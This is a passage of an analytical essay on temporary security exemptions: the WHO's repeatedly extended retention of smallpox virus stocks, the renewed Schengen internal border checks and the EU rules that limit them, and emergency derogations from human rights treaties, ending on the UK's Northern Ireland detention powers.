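The rule here is weaker than those in the Rome Statute, because Assembly resolutions of this kind do not legally bind governments. The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans germ weapons, also lets states keep dangerous agents for protective purposes. In other respects, keeping the stocks is a good example of a temporary security exemption, because it had an end date and the two countries that benefited asked for more time, largely on security grounds.

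### How a research condition replaced the date

| Year | What the Health Assembly decided | Limit on keeping the virus |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Recommended destruction | 30 June 1999, subject to a further decision |
| 1999 | Authorised "temporary retention" for research | Not later than 2002 |
| 2002 | Authorised "further, temporary, retention" | No date until research allows consensus on one |
| 2007 | Ordered a major review of the research | No date; discussion in 2011 |
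| 2011 | Reaffirmed the aim of destruction | No date; discussion in 2014 |
| 2014 | Asked for advice on synthetic biology | No date |
| 2016 | Asked for a review of research needs | No date; discussion in 2019 |
| 2019 | Discussed destruction again | No date; annual progress reports |
| 2024 | Supported further retention and research | No date; review in 2029 or sooner |

A 1999 WHO report explains that in 1996 the Assembly recommended destroying the stocks on 30 June 1999, but only after it had taken another decision to do so. Members were to use the three years to build a broader consensus, and if they failed to agree, the laboratories would keep the virus. The Independent's *World to be rid of smallpox 'by 2000'* reports that the United States had wanted to destroy the stocks earlier but gave way to countries that wanted more research.

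Consensus on destroying the virus seemed close for a while. In 1998 WHO asked all 191 members for their views. Of the 79 that replied, 74 favoured destruction, one opposed it and four were undecided, according to WHO. The experts WHO consulted in January 1999 were less united. Five wanted destruction by June, while two preferred to review the question first and destroy the virus eventually.

By then the United States had changed its position. After American and Russian resistance, the Assembly set a true expiry date by authorising "temporary retention up to not later than 2002", as WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001) words it. It also asked for a new group of experts to establish "what research, if any" was needed before members could agree on when to destroy the virus.

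The Assembly renewed it in 2002, but on very different terms. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed had made governments much more afraid of bioterrorism. In January 2002 WHO's Executive Board, a smaller body that prepares the Assembly's decisions, recommended dropping the deadline. CBS News reported that Japan, which had led calls for destruction, now supported the United States. China objected, but it had no seat on the board and could not block the consensus.

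The resolution that followed in May, reproduced in the National Library of Medicine's *Smallpox*, authorised "further, temporary, retention". It required all approved research to be "outcome-oriented and time-limited" but no longer set a time limit on retention. Members would set a new destruction date when the research results "allow consensus to be reached" on timing. The board had recommended a review by 2005, but the resolution contains no date. Frontline's *A virus lives on* (2002) concluded that the Assembly had decided to keep the virus indefinitely.

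Under the 2002 resolution, a destruction date can be set only after research has produced results and governments have agreed that the results are good enough. A few determined governments can therefore prevent a date even if scientists have finished every project. The 1999 decision required the United States and Russia to get new permission to keep their stocks after 2002, but the 2002 resolution lets them keep the stocks unless supporters of destruction obtain a new decision to stop them.

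### Attempts to set a new date

In 2006, African governments tried to restore a deadline. Namibia, speaking for 46 of them, proposed 30 June 2010, which would have left four years for unfinished research. The United States offered only a "major review", to be held in 2010. CIDRAP News (2006), an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, cites diplomats who called the mood "ugly" at times. Suwit Wibulpolprasert of Thailand, who chaired the working group, said they had negotiated in front of the elevator and "even in the restroom".

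The Assembly adopted the American idea in 2007. CIDRAP News' *WHO postpones smallpox virus destruction by 4 years* (2007) reports that members agreed to review all the research in 2010 and to discuss a destruction date in 2011. The critics won some restrictions in return. According to Third World Network, a Malaysian organisation that campaigns for developing countries, the resolution ruled out research involving genetic engineering of the virus.

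In 2011 the United States, Russia and their supporters asked for five more years. Dawn reported that some 20 countries were strongly opposed, including Iran, Malaysia, Thailand and Zimbabwe. *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* (CIDRAP News, 2011) describes how Margaret Chan, WHO's director-general, helped broker a compromise of three years. The shorter period gave the objectors little, because members had only set the date of their next discussion, and the two laboratories would not have to destroy anything in 2014 if governments still disagreed.

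The Assembly also reworded the research condition in 2011. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), the Assembly would set a destruction date when permitted by research outcomes "crucial to an improved public health response to an outbreak". Governments can always improve their response to an outbreak, so this condition is even harder to satisfy conclusively than the one adopted in 2002.

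The discussions in 2014, 2016 and 2019 produced no destruction date. The latest substantive discussion was in 2024, when, according to WHO, the Assembly "endorsed the continuing retention" of the virus. The secretariat's more restrained report to the 2025 Assembly, in WHO's *Progress reports*, says that members noted the benefits of the research for outbreaks of mpox (formerly monkeypox), a related disease, and said that research on vaccines, drugs and tests should continue. The next review is due by 2029, up to thirty years after the destruction date that the Assembly recommended in 1996.

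### Who decides whether the research is complete

The Assembly decides when to destroy the virus, but it depends on the Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, which WHO set up in 1999, to tell it what scientists still need. The two laboratories propose studies, the committee assesses them, and the WHO secretariat approves or refuses them. In 2018 it approved ten continuing projects. Talk With Rattan's *Trump’s W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025) notes that WHO can refuse permission even though it publicly describes its role as advisory.

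The laboratories that want to keep the virus also propose the work that justifies keeping it. Critics have long objected to this. In 2006 the African group asked for a more representative committee, and the United States accepted some changes. Third World Network's *Smallpox eradication* (2012) complains that American and Russian government scientists largely wrote the scientific part of the 2010 review, while the public health experts who assessed it found no compelling reason to keep the virus.

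The committee's members now come from every WHO region, and WHO lists David Ulaeto, a scientist at a British defence laboratory, as chair. Few people outside the two laboratories that hold the virus have worked with live variola in recent decades, so any competent committee would rely heavily on evidence from those laboratories. The Assembly has few independent ways to check the committee's advice, though this does not make the advice wrong.

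The research has produced useful medicines. Tecovirimat, the first drug approved to treat smallpox, received US approval in 2018 and later approvals in Canada, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Russia approved another antiviral, NIOCH-14, in 2022, as well as a new vaccine, OrthopoxVac. Scientists at both centres have developed faster diagnostic tests. Doctors have used some of these products against mpox. Between 2022 and 2024, 128 countries reported almost 125,000 confirmed mpox cases.

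As the products arrived, the committee at first narrowed the list of reasons to keep the virus. At its 2018 meeting, most members thought nobody needed live variola for new vaccines beyond the studies already approved. They were divided on diagnostic tests. A majority said scientists still needed the virus for antivirals, and recommended a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat. Live virus matters more for antivirals because there are no smallpox patients to test a drug on, so regulators have to judge it from laboratory and animal studies.

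US regulators approved such a drug, brincidofovir, in 2021, but the committee still asked for more. In October 2023 it concluded that access to live virus was still essential and that developing further antivirals was not a short-term task, according to WHO. In November 2024 it again recommended more antivirals, noting that resistance to tecovirimat had appeared in rare cases, in mpox patients who needed long treatment. This is a sound medical reason to want another drug, but resistance can appear to any drug, so the same reason could justify developing new ones indefinitely.

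The stated purpose of the research has also broadened. In 1999 the Assembly asked what work remained before it could destroy a virus that no longer infected anyone. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* explains that the committee now recommends, by consensus, keeping the virus both to prepare for smallpox and to help prevent and respond to mpox. Mpox still circulates in people and animals, and nobody expects research on it to finish soon. If the stocks are also kept for mpox research, completing the smallpox programme will not be enough to end their retention.

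As early as 2012, the People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* to WHO's board argued that the number of projects should be falling towards zero after the major review but was rising instead.

### The argument for keeping the virus

The United States and Russia argue for keeping their stocks because the virus may also exist elsewhere. The Soviet Union weaponized smallpox, and *Box the Pox* (2024), by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US policy group, says that the former Soviet Union never provided evidence of having destroyed all of it. According to Talk With Rattan, US intelligence believes that Russia is probably hiding some of the virus for military use. Terrorists might also acquire it. CBS News reported that Kenneth Bernard, the US assistant surgeon general, told the Assembly in 2002 that the danger of a deliberate release was "small but growing".

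Laboratories have also lost track of samples. In June 2014 staff at a US facility found 16 old vials, and tests showed that six contained live variola. Nobody had hidden them, but staff had missed them in every inventory for decades. Destroying the declared US and Russian stocks would eliminate only the virus that WHO already inspects. A hidden or forgotten sample could still cause an outbreak among populations that mostly stopped vaccinating in the 1970s. On this view, governments should test drugs against the real virus before an attack, when there is time to correct mistakes.

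The argument is strongest for antivirals and much weaker for vaccines, which manufacturers make from other, milder viruses. WHO estimated in 2019 that countries together held 600 to 700 million doses of smallpox vaccine. An outbreak would also supply live virus for research, but too late to test a drug beforehand. Hidden stocks are therefore a good reason to have medicines ready, but they justify keeping variola only as long as scientists need it to develop those medicines.

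### The argument for destroying it

Iran and its allies argue that the stocks could be stolen or released by accident. The Moscow Times' *Russia, U.S. Get to Keep Smallpox Stocks* (2011) reports that by then Iran was saying the stocks could fall into the wrong hands and that scientists could make vaccines and antivirals without live virus. A single escape could undo the eradication campaign, and the victims might live far from Atlanta or Novosibirsk. The 2014 discovery also supports this side, because it happened in a country with some of the world's best-funded laboratories.

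The risk at the two authorised sites is probably low. WHO inspectors have repeatedly found that the sites meet international standards, although they have also recommended many improvements. But the risk recurs every year, while further research tends to bring less benefit once safe vaccines and working drugs exist. The safety case for destroying the stocks has therefore become stronger since 1999, provided that the existing medicines are good enough.

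Supporters of destruction also accuse the United States and Russia of breaking a promise, because developing countries accepted short delays on the understanding that destruction would follow. "It's been 30 years since we agreed to keep the stocks," an Iranian envoy said in 2011. The benefits have also been uneven. The advisory committee acknowledged in 2023 that countries had not had fair access to vaccines and drugs during the global mpox outbreak. Poorer countries share the risk of an accident but may wait longest for the medicines that are supposed to justify that risk.

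Iran's conduct weakened its case somewhat. Nils Daulaire, a US delegate in 2011, said that Iran objected to a provision requiring every country to report any smallpox virus it held and what had happened to earlier stocks. Seven other countries supported the objection. Such reports would not have exposed a government that lied, but they could have helped to find forgotten samples and would have answered part of the American argument about undeclared samples.

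### What laboratory synthesis changes

In 2015 a WHO expert group concluded that advances in synthetic biology had increased the risk of smallpox returning. In 2016 the advisory committee learned that scientists had made horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, without using a natural sample. The Assembly has considered the risk from synthetic biology in each of its main discussions since.

Destroying the stocks can no longer guarantee eradication if somebody could synthesize the virus, although the Chinese ambassador, Sha Zukang, called early destruction "the only fundamental guarantee" of it in 2002. The possibility of synthesis also means that governments need vaccines and drugs more than they did when the Assembly first set a destruction date.

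Synthesis also weakens a main argument for retention, because destruction would no longer be irreversible. If scientists urgently needed variola, governments could in principle authorise them to recreate it, although WHO's rules now prohibit any attempt to do so and an exception would carry its own dangers. The committee's 2021 discussion of COVID-19 gives this argument some support. According to WHO's summary, members noted that researchers had developed tests and vaccines very quickly, partly because they had shared the virus's genetic sequence worldwide. The comparison is limited because COVID-19 researchers also had millions of patients in whom to test their products.

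The People's Health Movement's *Smallpox eradication* says that nobody could have synthesised the virus if governments had destroyed it in 1996, because scientists had not yet sequenced it. This appears to be mistaken, since The Independent reported that year that scientists were already confident they had the full genetic blueprint, which was one reason they felt able to give up the virus itself.

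On balance, the possibility of synthesizing the virus weakens the argument that destroying the stocks would guarantee against smallpox. It barely weakens the argument for destroying them to prevent accidents, because the two collections could leak whether or not anyone else can make the virus. A greater threat of smallpox also does not prove that scientists need live variola, since that depends on which tests regulators require.

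Its clearest effect has been to make it harder to say when the exemption should end. In 1999 the remaining work looked like a list that scientists could finish. Once the purpose became protection against a technology that keeps improving, the research had no obvious end point. The 2015 expert group said that the risk "continues to evolve", and a government can say the same at every future review.

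### Why no vote has ended retention

Each country has one vote in the Assembly, but the Assembly usually decides by consensus. Replies to WHO's survey suggest that supporters of destruction might well have won a vote in 1998, although 112 members did not answer. The result would have been hard to enforce because WHO cannot seize the virus. If the United States and Russia had rejected it, they might also have refused the inspections and research limits that they accept voluntarily. Governments worried about safety therefore had reason to prefer supervised retention to an order that the two countries might ignore.

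The coalition for destruction then shrank. Japan had left it by 2002. China was the lone dissenter that year, but by 2011 it supported the American position. African governments, once among the firmest advocates of a deadline, also divided. Third World Network lists Ethiopia and Lesotho among the first sponsors of the 2011 retention proposal, with the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda joining later. Daulaire attributed the change to growing concern in the region about biological attacks and related diseases.

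Since 2002, the United States and Russia have not needed to win a vote to keep their stocks of smallpox virus, because the stocks remain in place if the Health Assembly fails to agree. In the Security Council, by contrast, abstentions ended the peacekeepers' immunity in 2004.

The Assembly has extended retention many times, no destruction date is in force, and neither laboratory is visibly preparing to destroy its collection. The 2002 resolution came close to making the exemption permanent because it formally removed the destruction date. But the Assembly kept the word "temporary", and in 2007 and 2011 it reaffirmed that the two countries should eventually destroy the virus.

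The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO, which grants the exemption, on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). In March a group of US senators asked the administration whether it still recognised WHO's authority over inspections of the American stock, and how it would now check on Russia's. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Kaine (2026), they warned that Russia could use American non-compliance as an excuse for its own.

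Inspections have continued so far. A WHO team visited VECTOR in November 2025 and the CDC laboratory in Atlanta from 27 April to 1 May 2026. WHO (2026) reports that the team found nothing in Atlanta that needed immediate correction. But the United States is no longer a WHO member, so it has neither a vote in the Assembly nor a member's duties. Unless it rejoins before the 2029 review, any new destruction date would depend on the cooperation of a non-member government.

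## Border checks inside the Schengen area

European governments that want to keep checking passports at their shared borders can renew the exemption themselves by sending a letter, whereas the United States had to win a vote in the Security Council.

The Schengen area is a zone of more than 450 million people whose governments have agreed not to check anyone crossing from one member country to another. It includes most of the European Union (EU) and a few associated countries, such as Norway and Switzerland. Temporary checks at these borders closely resemble a time-limited security exemption in an international agreement, except that the rule is EU law. A court interprets it, and the European Commission supervises compliance and can sue governments that break it. Few international agreements have such a court or supervisor.

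### The exception and its time limits

Under the Schengen Borders Code, the EU regulation on border crossings, a government may bring back checks if it faces "a serious threat to public policy or internal security". The checks must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The government decides for itself whether these conditions are met, and notifies the Commission, the European Parliament, the Council (where member governments meet) and the other members.

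The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1717* (2024) rewrote the time limits with effect from 10 July 2024.

| Situation | Maximum before the reform | Maximum since the reform | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable threat | Two months (Article 28) | Three months (Article 25a) | The government concerned |
| Foreseeable threat | Six months (Article 25) | Two years, plus two extensions of six months in a "major exceptional situation" (Article 25a) | The government concerned |
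| Serious failings at the EU's external border | Two years (Article 29) | Two years (Article 29) | The government concerned, on the Council's recommendation |
| Large-scale public health emergency | No separate rule | Six months at a time, with no overall limit (Article 28) | The Council authorises the checks |

Under the new Article 27a, the Commission or any member state can issue an opinion objecting to a government's checks. The Commission must issue one when a renewal brings the total to twelve months, and must then hold consultations. The government must take the results into account but may continue the checks because, as before the reform, nobody can veto them.

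A state can keep an exemption of this kind from expiring by submitting another notification. A short time limit therefore requires little more than paperwork from the state, even though expiry by default should favour the rule against internal border checks.

The maximum also applies to each threat separately. Article 25(3) treats a threat as the same if the government justifies the renewal on "the same grounds" as the original checks. A government can start a new period by citing different grounds, which it writes itself.

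### From 35 notifications to 500

The European Commission's *Member States’ notifications of the temporary reintroduction of border control* (2026), a running list that starts in October 2006, has 35 entries up to the end of 2014. By 10 August 2026 it had 500 in total. The early entries are mostly for summits, football championships and similar events, and the longest of these checks lasted about a month. Iceland twice checked flights because members of the Hells Angels were coming to visit a local motorcycle club. After the bombing and shootings in Norway in July 2011, Norway checked its borders for three days and Sweden for ten hours.

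The 465 entries since then exaggerate the change somewhat. More than 180 of them mention COVID-19, and some governments renewed every few weeks, so a single episode could produce half a dozen entries. Continuity is a better measure, and six countries (Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Norway and Sweden) have had checks at some of their internal borders almost continuously since the winter of 2015–16.

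Germany reintroduced border checks on 13 September 2015, when large numbers of refugees were arriving through Austria, and eight other states followed that autumn. *What Happens After the Court of Justice Has Given its Ruling* (Salomon 2025) traces how five states then kept their checks in place under a series of legal provisions. They used the rule for unforeseeable threats until its two-month limit ran out, and then the rule for foreseeable threats. From May 2016 to November 2017 they relied on Council recommendations under Article 29. When the last of these expired, they returned to the rule for foreseeable threats, Article 25, which has a six-month limit, and kept renewing the checks.

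### France's 24 notifications

France relied on its own notifications throughout. The table groups these notifications by the reasons given in the Commission's list. "Secondary movements" are journeys by migrants or asylum seekers from one Schengen country to another.

| Period | Notifications | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November – 13 December 2015 | 1 | UN climate conference in Paris |
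| 14 December 2015 – 26 May 2016 | 1 | State of emergency after the Paris attacks |
| 27 May – 26 July 2016 | 1 | European football championship, Tour de France |
| 26 July 2016 – 26 January 2017 | 1 | State of emergency after the Nice attack |
| 27 January 2017 – 30 October 2018 | 4 | "Persistent terrorist threat" |
| November 2018 – October 2019 | 2 | Terrorism, situation at the external borders; political meetings in the first |
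| 31 October 2019 – October 2020 | 2 | Terrorism, COVID-19; secondary movements and a political event in the first |
| November 2020 – April 2021 | 1 | Terrorism, situation at the external borders |
| May 2021 – October 2022 | 3 | "Continuous terrorist threat", secondary movements, COVID-19 |
| November 2022 – April 2023 | 1 | "New terrorist threats", organised crime, irregular migration, war in Ukraine |
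| May – October 2023 | 1 | "New terrorist threats", Rugby World Cup, irregular migration |
| November 2023 – April 2024 | 1 | "New terrorist threats", situation at the external borders |
| May – October 2024 | 1 | Olympic Games, terrorism after an attack in Moscow, irregular migration |
| November 2024 – April 2025 | 1 | Terrorism, smuggling networks, Channel crossings, violence among migrants |
| May 2025 – April 2026 | 2 | "Persistent jihadist threats", antisemitic attacks, smuggling, Channel crossings |
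| May – October 2026 | 1 | The same threats "continued", instability abroad, G7 summit in Évian |

France planned its first checks for the climate conference, and they happened to start on 13 November 2015, the day of the attacks. A month later, France justified the checks by the state of emergency, under which it also suspended some human rights guarantees. In 2016 it cited football and cycling events, and then a second attack. A reasonable person could call each of these distinct events a new threat.

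From January 2017 the reason given was usually a general danger of terrorism, which has no obvious end. Migration was gradually added as a reason and now takes up much of the text of the notifications. Since November 2017 every notification has been for six months, the longest period the Schengen Borders Code allows at one time.

### The judgment of 2022

Stefan Salomon, a legal scholar, was driving home to Graz from Croatia in August 2019 when Austrian police asked for his passport. He refused to show it because he believed the checks broke EU law, and he was fined €36. He challenged the fine, and an Austrian court referred the legal questions to the EU Court of Justice (joined cases C-368/20 and C-369/20).

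Austria reasonably argued that a government still has to protect people from a danger that persists after six months. Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, the advocate general who advised the judges, largely agreed. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Cases C-368/20 and C-369/20 Landespolizeidirektion Steiermark* (2021), he thought a government facing a persistent serious threat could exceed the six-month limit on border checks under particularly strict conditions.

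The court disagreed, ruling on 26 April 2022 that six months was the maximum for border controls in response to any one threat, and that a government could reintroduce them only if a new threat arose. ELENA Forum's *CJEU Schengen Borders Code precludes border controls being temporarily introduced* summarises the judgment.

All six governments began another term of border checks within three weeks. On the Commission's list, Germany and Norway gave the same reasons as before. Austria, Denmark and Sweden added the danger of weapons coming from Ukraine, which Russia had invaded in February. This danger was new, but it is harder to see why it justified keeping checks that had begun in 2015.

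France's entry for May 2022 still cites a "continuous" terrorist threat. The next entry, for November, and the two after it cite "new terrorist threats". The new wording matches what the judgment required, but the list only summarises longer letters, so it doesn't prove that officials had rewritten their case to satisfy the court. After the 2024 reform allowed longer checks for the same threat, the entries again described the threat as "persistent" and "continued".

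### How the reform reset the clock

Salomon argues that the member states and the Commission pushed for the reform to escape the judgment, and that they legalised a plainly unlawful situation. The timing complicates this account, because the Commission had proposed changes to the code in December 2021, four months before the judges ruled. But the final text gave governments most of what they had lost in court. The maximum length of checks for a foreseeable threat rose from six months to two years, or three in exceptional cases.

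In return, governments accepted more scrutiny. After six months they must include a risk assessment with each renewal, and after twelve months they must report on how the checks have worked. A government that wants to keep checks beyond two years must explain why alternatives have failed. The European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, called the Schengen and asylum reforms together a mixture of "half-hearted structural reforms" and deference to governments' preferences.

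The European Commission counts all the reform's new periods from 10 July 2024, as it explains in its opinion on the Netherlands, *Commission Opinion of 2 June 2026 on the necessity and proportionality* (2026). Nearly nine years of earlier German and Austrian checks therefore do not count towards the maximum.

In March 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, upheld the French checks as justified and proportionate. RFI, the French international broadcaster, reports that the judges treated a decision of October 2024 as a new reintroduction of checks, although France had never stopped checking. On the court's reading, the two-year period ended on 31 October 2026, instead of in July 2026 as it would have from the Commission's starting date.

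The Bavarian Higher Administrative Court found German border checks unlawful in March 2025 and again in April 2026, and a court in Koblenz reached the same conclusion later that month. *At Germany's Service* (Salomon and Leon Züllig, Verfassungsblog, 2026) reports that the interior minister dismissed each ruling as a decision on an individual case.

### The Commission's nine opinions

On 2 June 2026 the Commission issued its first opinions under the new rules, on Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Slovenia and Sweden. They were late. The Commission itself says its duty to assess the Dutch checks arose on 25 April 2025, more than thirteen months earlier.

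The Commission accepted that the governments had "genuine and legitimate concerns", but recommended that all nine work towards phasing out the checks. The European Commission's *Commission issues opinions on temporary internal border controls in Schengen Area* (2026) lists alternatives, including non-systematic police checks, mobile fingerprint or face identification, and vehicle tracking. It also points to the EU's new migration pact, then about to take effect, and to an electronic register of travellers entering and leaving the area. The announcement sets no deadline for lifting the checks.

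The Commission criticised several governments for late notifications, weak risk assessments and poor explanations of why police checks would not be enough. Its strongest criticism was of Germany, which had extended its checks to all its land borders in September 2024. The Commission said Germany had described some threats too vaguely for anyone to judge whether the checks were necessary, and had not taken enough account of falling migration. But the Commission did not declare any country's checks unlawful, and Züllig and Salomon point out that it left out the German judgments that had found checks unlawful. Salomon brought the 2022 case and so is not a neutral observer, but the omission is striking in a document about legality.

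France received a milder opinion. *Internal border controls within the Schengen Area*, an analysis by Mission Opérationnelle Transfrontalière, a French organisation for border regions, notes that the Commission had received very few complaints that the French checks disrupted traffic.

Two days later Magnus Brunner, the commissioner for migration, told ministers in Luxembourg that "the time has come to phase out internal border controls", Eunews (2026) reported. Germany had no plans to end its controls soon, according to *European Commission criticises border controls as Germany rules out their swift removal* (2026), published by OSW, a Warsaw research institute.

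| Country | Main reasons in its latest notification | Position on 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Irregular migration, strain on asylum services | Renewed for three months, to 15 September |
| Denmark | Russian sabotage, terrorism | Renewed for four months, to 11 November |
| France | Terrorism, smuggling, irregular migration | Existing term to 31 October |
| Germany | Irregular migration, smuggling | Existing term to 15 September |
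| Italy | Terrorists entering among migrants | Renewed for six months, to 18 December |
| Netherlands | Asylum numbers, overcrowded reception centres | Renewed for less than four months, to 30 September |
| Norway | Russian sabotage, threats to the energy sector | Existing term to 11 November |
| Slovenia | Terrorism, organised crime, threats from Russia and Belarus | Ended on 11 June |
| Sweden | Organised crime, Islamist violence | Existing term to 11 November |

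Some of the renewals are shorter than the usual six months, but the opinions probably did not cause this. The Dutch government sent its notification on 8 May, and the code required Austria and Italy to send theirs in May too.

The checks were also still spreading. In August 2026 Italy began checking arrivals from Spain by air and sea after many people had entered Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast. A week later Spain began checking arrivals from Italy, and its checks became the 500th entry on the list.

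### What the checks achieve

Governments make three different arguments for the checks. The first is terrorism, a real danger that has continued past every deadline. Even the 2024 regulation states in its preamble that a serious threat "is not necessarily limited in time". The second is sabotage and crime directed from abroad. Norway limits its checks to ports with ferries to the rest of the area, a narrow response to a fairly specific danger. The third is irregular migration. Governments say that people who should have claimed asylum elsewhere are overwhelming their housing and services.

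The Dutch case offers the best evidence on the third argument. In the first year of checks, which began in December 2024, border police refused entry to about 533 people and arrested 265, of whom 39 were suspected of human smuggling. But the Dutch Court of Auditors, whose findings the Commission cites, concluded that the checks did not reduce asylum applications. Officers intercepted less than 1 percent of asylum seekers at the border. The auditors found the checks more effective than the earlier police patrols against illegal migration, but not against cross-border crime.

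Migration has also fallen for other reasons. Unauthorised crossings of the EU's external borders dropped from 240,199 in 2024 to 180,429 in 2025. Dutch asylum applications fell 16 percent in 2024, and the Dutch checks began only near the end of that year.

There is less evidence about the checks' effect on terrorism. Yves Pascouau of Forum Réfugiés, a French refugee organisation, told RFI that to his knowledge the French checks had never led to a terrorist's arrest. The checks might still deter people whom the police never see, but a government that has renewed them for more than ten years could be expected to have better evidence.

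Critics also object to how police carry out the checks. Anafé, a French network that supports migrants at the borders, reports racial profiling, obstacles to claiming asylum and unlawful returns. A Berlin court ruled against the German authorities for turning back an asylum seeker at the Polish border. The checks also delay commuters and haulage companies, although spot checks have kept the delays short in some places.

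The checks last partly because most travellers barely notice them, so governments face little pressure to end them. Lifting them is politically riskier, because voters would blame the minister responsible if an attack or a rise in arrivals soon followed.

### Why the limit, the court and the Commission did not end the checks

The time limit on border checks was clear, but it applied to each threat, so governments could extend the checks by describing the threat anew every six months. After judges partly restricted this practice, the same governments, as members of the Council, helped write a longer limit into law.

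Litigation was slow, and Austria renewed its checks five times between Salomon's fine and the judgment. The judgment bound the Austrian courts handling his case and set the interpretation of the code that other courts had to follow, but it did not order any government to end its checks. Someone had to bring a new case in each country, against newer notifications that gave different reasons, and the French and German results show how far national judges could diverge.

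The Commission cannot veto border checks. It can take a government to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law, but it has not done so over these checks. Züllig and Salomon attribute this to the Commission needing the same governments' support when it proposes legislation. Before the reform, it had issued only one opinion on such checks, in 2015, which found the German and Austrian measures justified. It had also proposed the Council recommendations that kept five countries' checks going until 2017.

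Other governments could have objected, since any member state may issue an opinion, but many of them run checks themselves. Poland began checking its border with Germany in July 2025 and later complained of more illegal migrants on its own side of that border. Such retaliation gives Germany some reason to reconsider, but it also means that one more government benefits from lenient rules on checks.

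Some governments have lifted their checks. Slovenia had checked its borders with Croatia and Hungary since October 2023 and stopped on 11 June 2026, the day before the migration pact began to apply. During the reform, it had argued that two years was long enough for any country. Czechia, Poland and Slovakia ended a round of checks at Slovakia's borders in early 2024, and the pandemic checks had ended by 2022. In 2025 Slovakia lifted checks against foot-and-mouth disease more than six weeks early. Checks usually ended when the danger they were meant to address had visibly passed.

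The longest-running checks count as renewed without end, but the Netherlands may be moving towards a different outcome. In a November 2025 notification, the Dutch government said it was changing national law to strengthen police checks near the border and hoped to have the changes in force in spring 2026. Dutch law had limited how often and how long officers could check traffic in one place, which was one reason the government preferred formal border checks. If the new law removes enough of those limits, police checks will replace the exemption, and drivers may notice little difference. The Commission's advice to use more police checks and vehicle tracking could have the same effect in other countries.

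The first border checks to reach the new three-year maximum will do so in July 2027, counting from the Commission's starting date. By the Conseil d'État's count, the French period ends that October. A government that wants to continue its checks beyond the maximum will have to persuade a court that its grounds are new.

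## Emergency suspensions of human rights treaties

Human rights treaties let a government derogate, or suspend some of its treaty duties, for as long as an emergency requires. They set no maximum period, whereas Schengen governments can renew border checks only up to a limit, even if they can argue that the period should start again. The government is also the first to judge whether there is an emergency and what it requires.

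The European Convention on Human Rights binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, and individuals can take those governments to the European Court of Human Rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a UN treaty with members worldwide. The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, monitors it but cannot issue binding judgments. A derogation from either treaty depends on a condition instead of having an end date, so it continues until the government withdraws it or a court rejects it.

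### What governments may suspend, and for how long

Negotiators included derogation clauses because they expected governments to restrict rights in a crisis even if the treaties forbade it. *Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss 2011), a statistical study of derogations, recounts a British argument from 1947 that states at war were not strictly bound by treaties unless the treaties provided otherwise, so a clause on emergencies would at least protect some rights in wartime.

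Article 15 of the Convention sets three conditions. A war or other public emergency must be "threatening the life of the nation". The government's measures must go no further than the emergency strictly requires and must not breach its other duties under international law. Article 4 of the Covenant has nearly the same conditions, but also requires the government to proclaim the emergency officially and forbids measures that discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion.

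Under both treaties, no emergency can justify torture, slavery or punishment under a retroactive law. Both also protect the right to life, although the Convention makes an exception for deaths from lawful acts of war. The Covenant adds freedom of thought, conscience and religion, recognition as a person before the law, and a ban on imprisonment for failing to fulfil a contract. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) argues that a state also may not weaken a detainee's right to have a court decide without delay whether the detention is lawful. That right appears in Article 9 of the Covenant, which Article 4 does not list among the protected provisions.

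A government does not need permission to derogate, but it must notify the secretary general of the Council of Europe, or the UN secretary-general for the Covenant, of its measures and the reasons for them. It must write again when the measures end. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), a notice sent twelve days after the measures took effect was prompt enough, while a delay of three months was too long. Neither treaty requires the government to give an expected end date.

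The UN committee says derogations must be "exceptional and temporary", and the European Court of Human Rights' guide *Derogation in time of emergency* (2022) also describes them as temporary. But the guide notes that the Court's case law has never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary, and that an emergency can last for many years.

Judges have rarely denied that an emergency exists, though they did so for the Greek military government that took power in 1967 and for Armenia, which had declared an emergency over election protests in its capital. They have been stricter about what governments do during an emergency. In *Aksoy* (1996), the Court accepted that Kurdish militant attacks in south-east Turkey were an emergency, but ruled that this did not justify holding a man for at least 14 days without bringing him before a judge. According to the guide, the Court applies the test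 of necessity more strictly as an emergency becomes less intense.

### Northern Ireland and the seven-day detention power

The United Kingdom derogated from both treaties because of the conflict in Northern Ireland. An early British notice under the Covenant, reproduced in *Civil and Political Rights*, covered nine provisions, including those on liberty, fair trial, free expression and peaceful assembly.

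In November 1974, days after bombs in Birmingham killed 21 people, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. Police could hold a terrorism suspect for 48 hours, and a minister could add five more days without involving a judge. Parliament renewed or replaced the act for 25 years.

The UK withdrew its derogation in August 1984 but kept the seven-day detention power, which it considered compatible with the Convention. That autumn, police arrested Terence Brogan and three other men, held them for between four days six hours and six days sixteen and a half hours, and released them without charge. In *Brogan and Others*, on 29 November 1988, the European Court ruled that even the shortest of these periods was too long, because Article 5 of the Convention requires police to bring a detainee "promptly" before a judge.

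The government derogated again on 23 December, less than four weeks after the judgment, rather than shorten the detention or give judges control over it. It argued that judges who approved detention on secret evidence would lose their reputation for independence.

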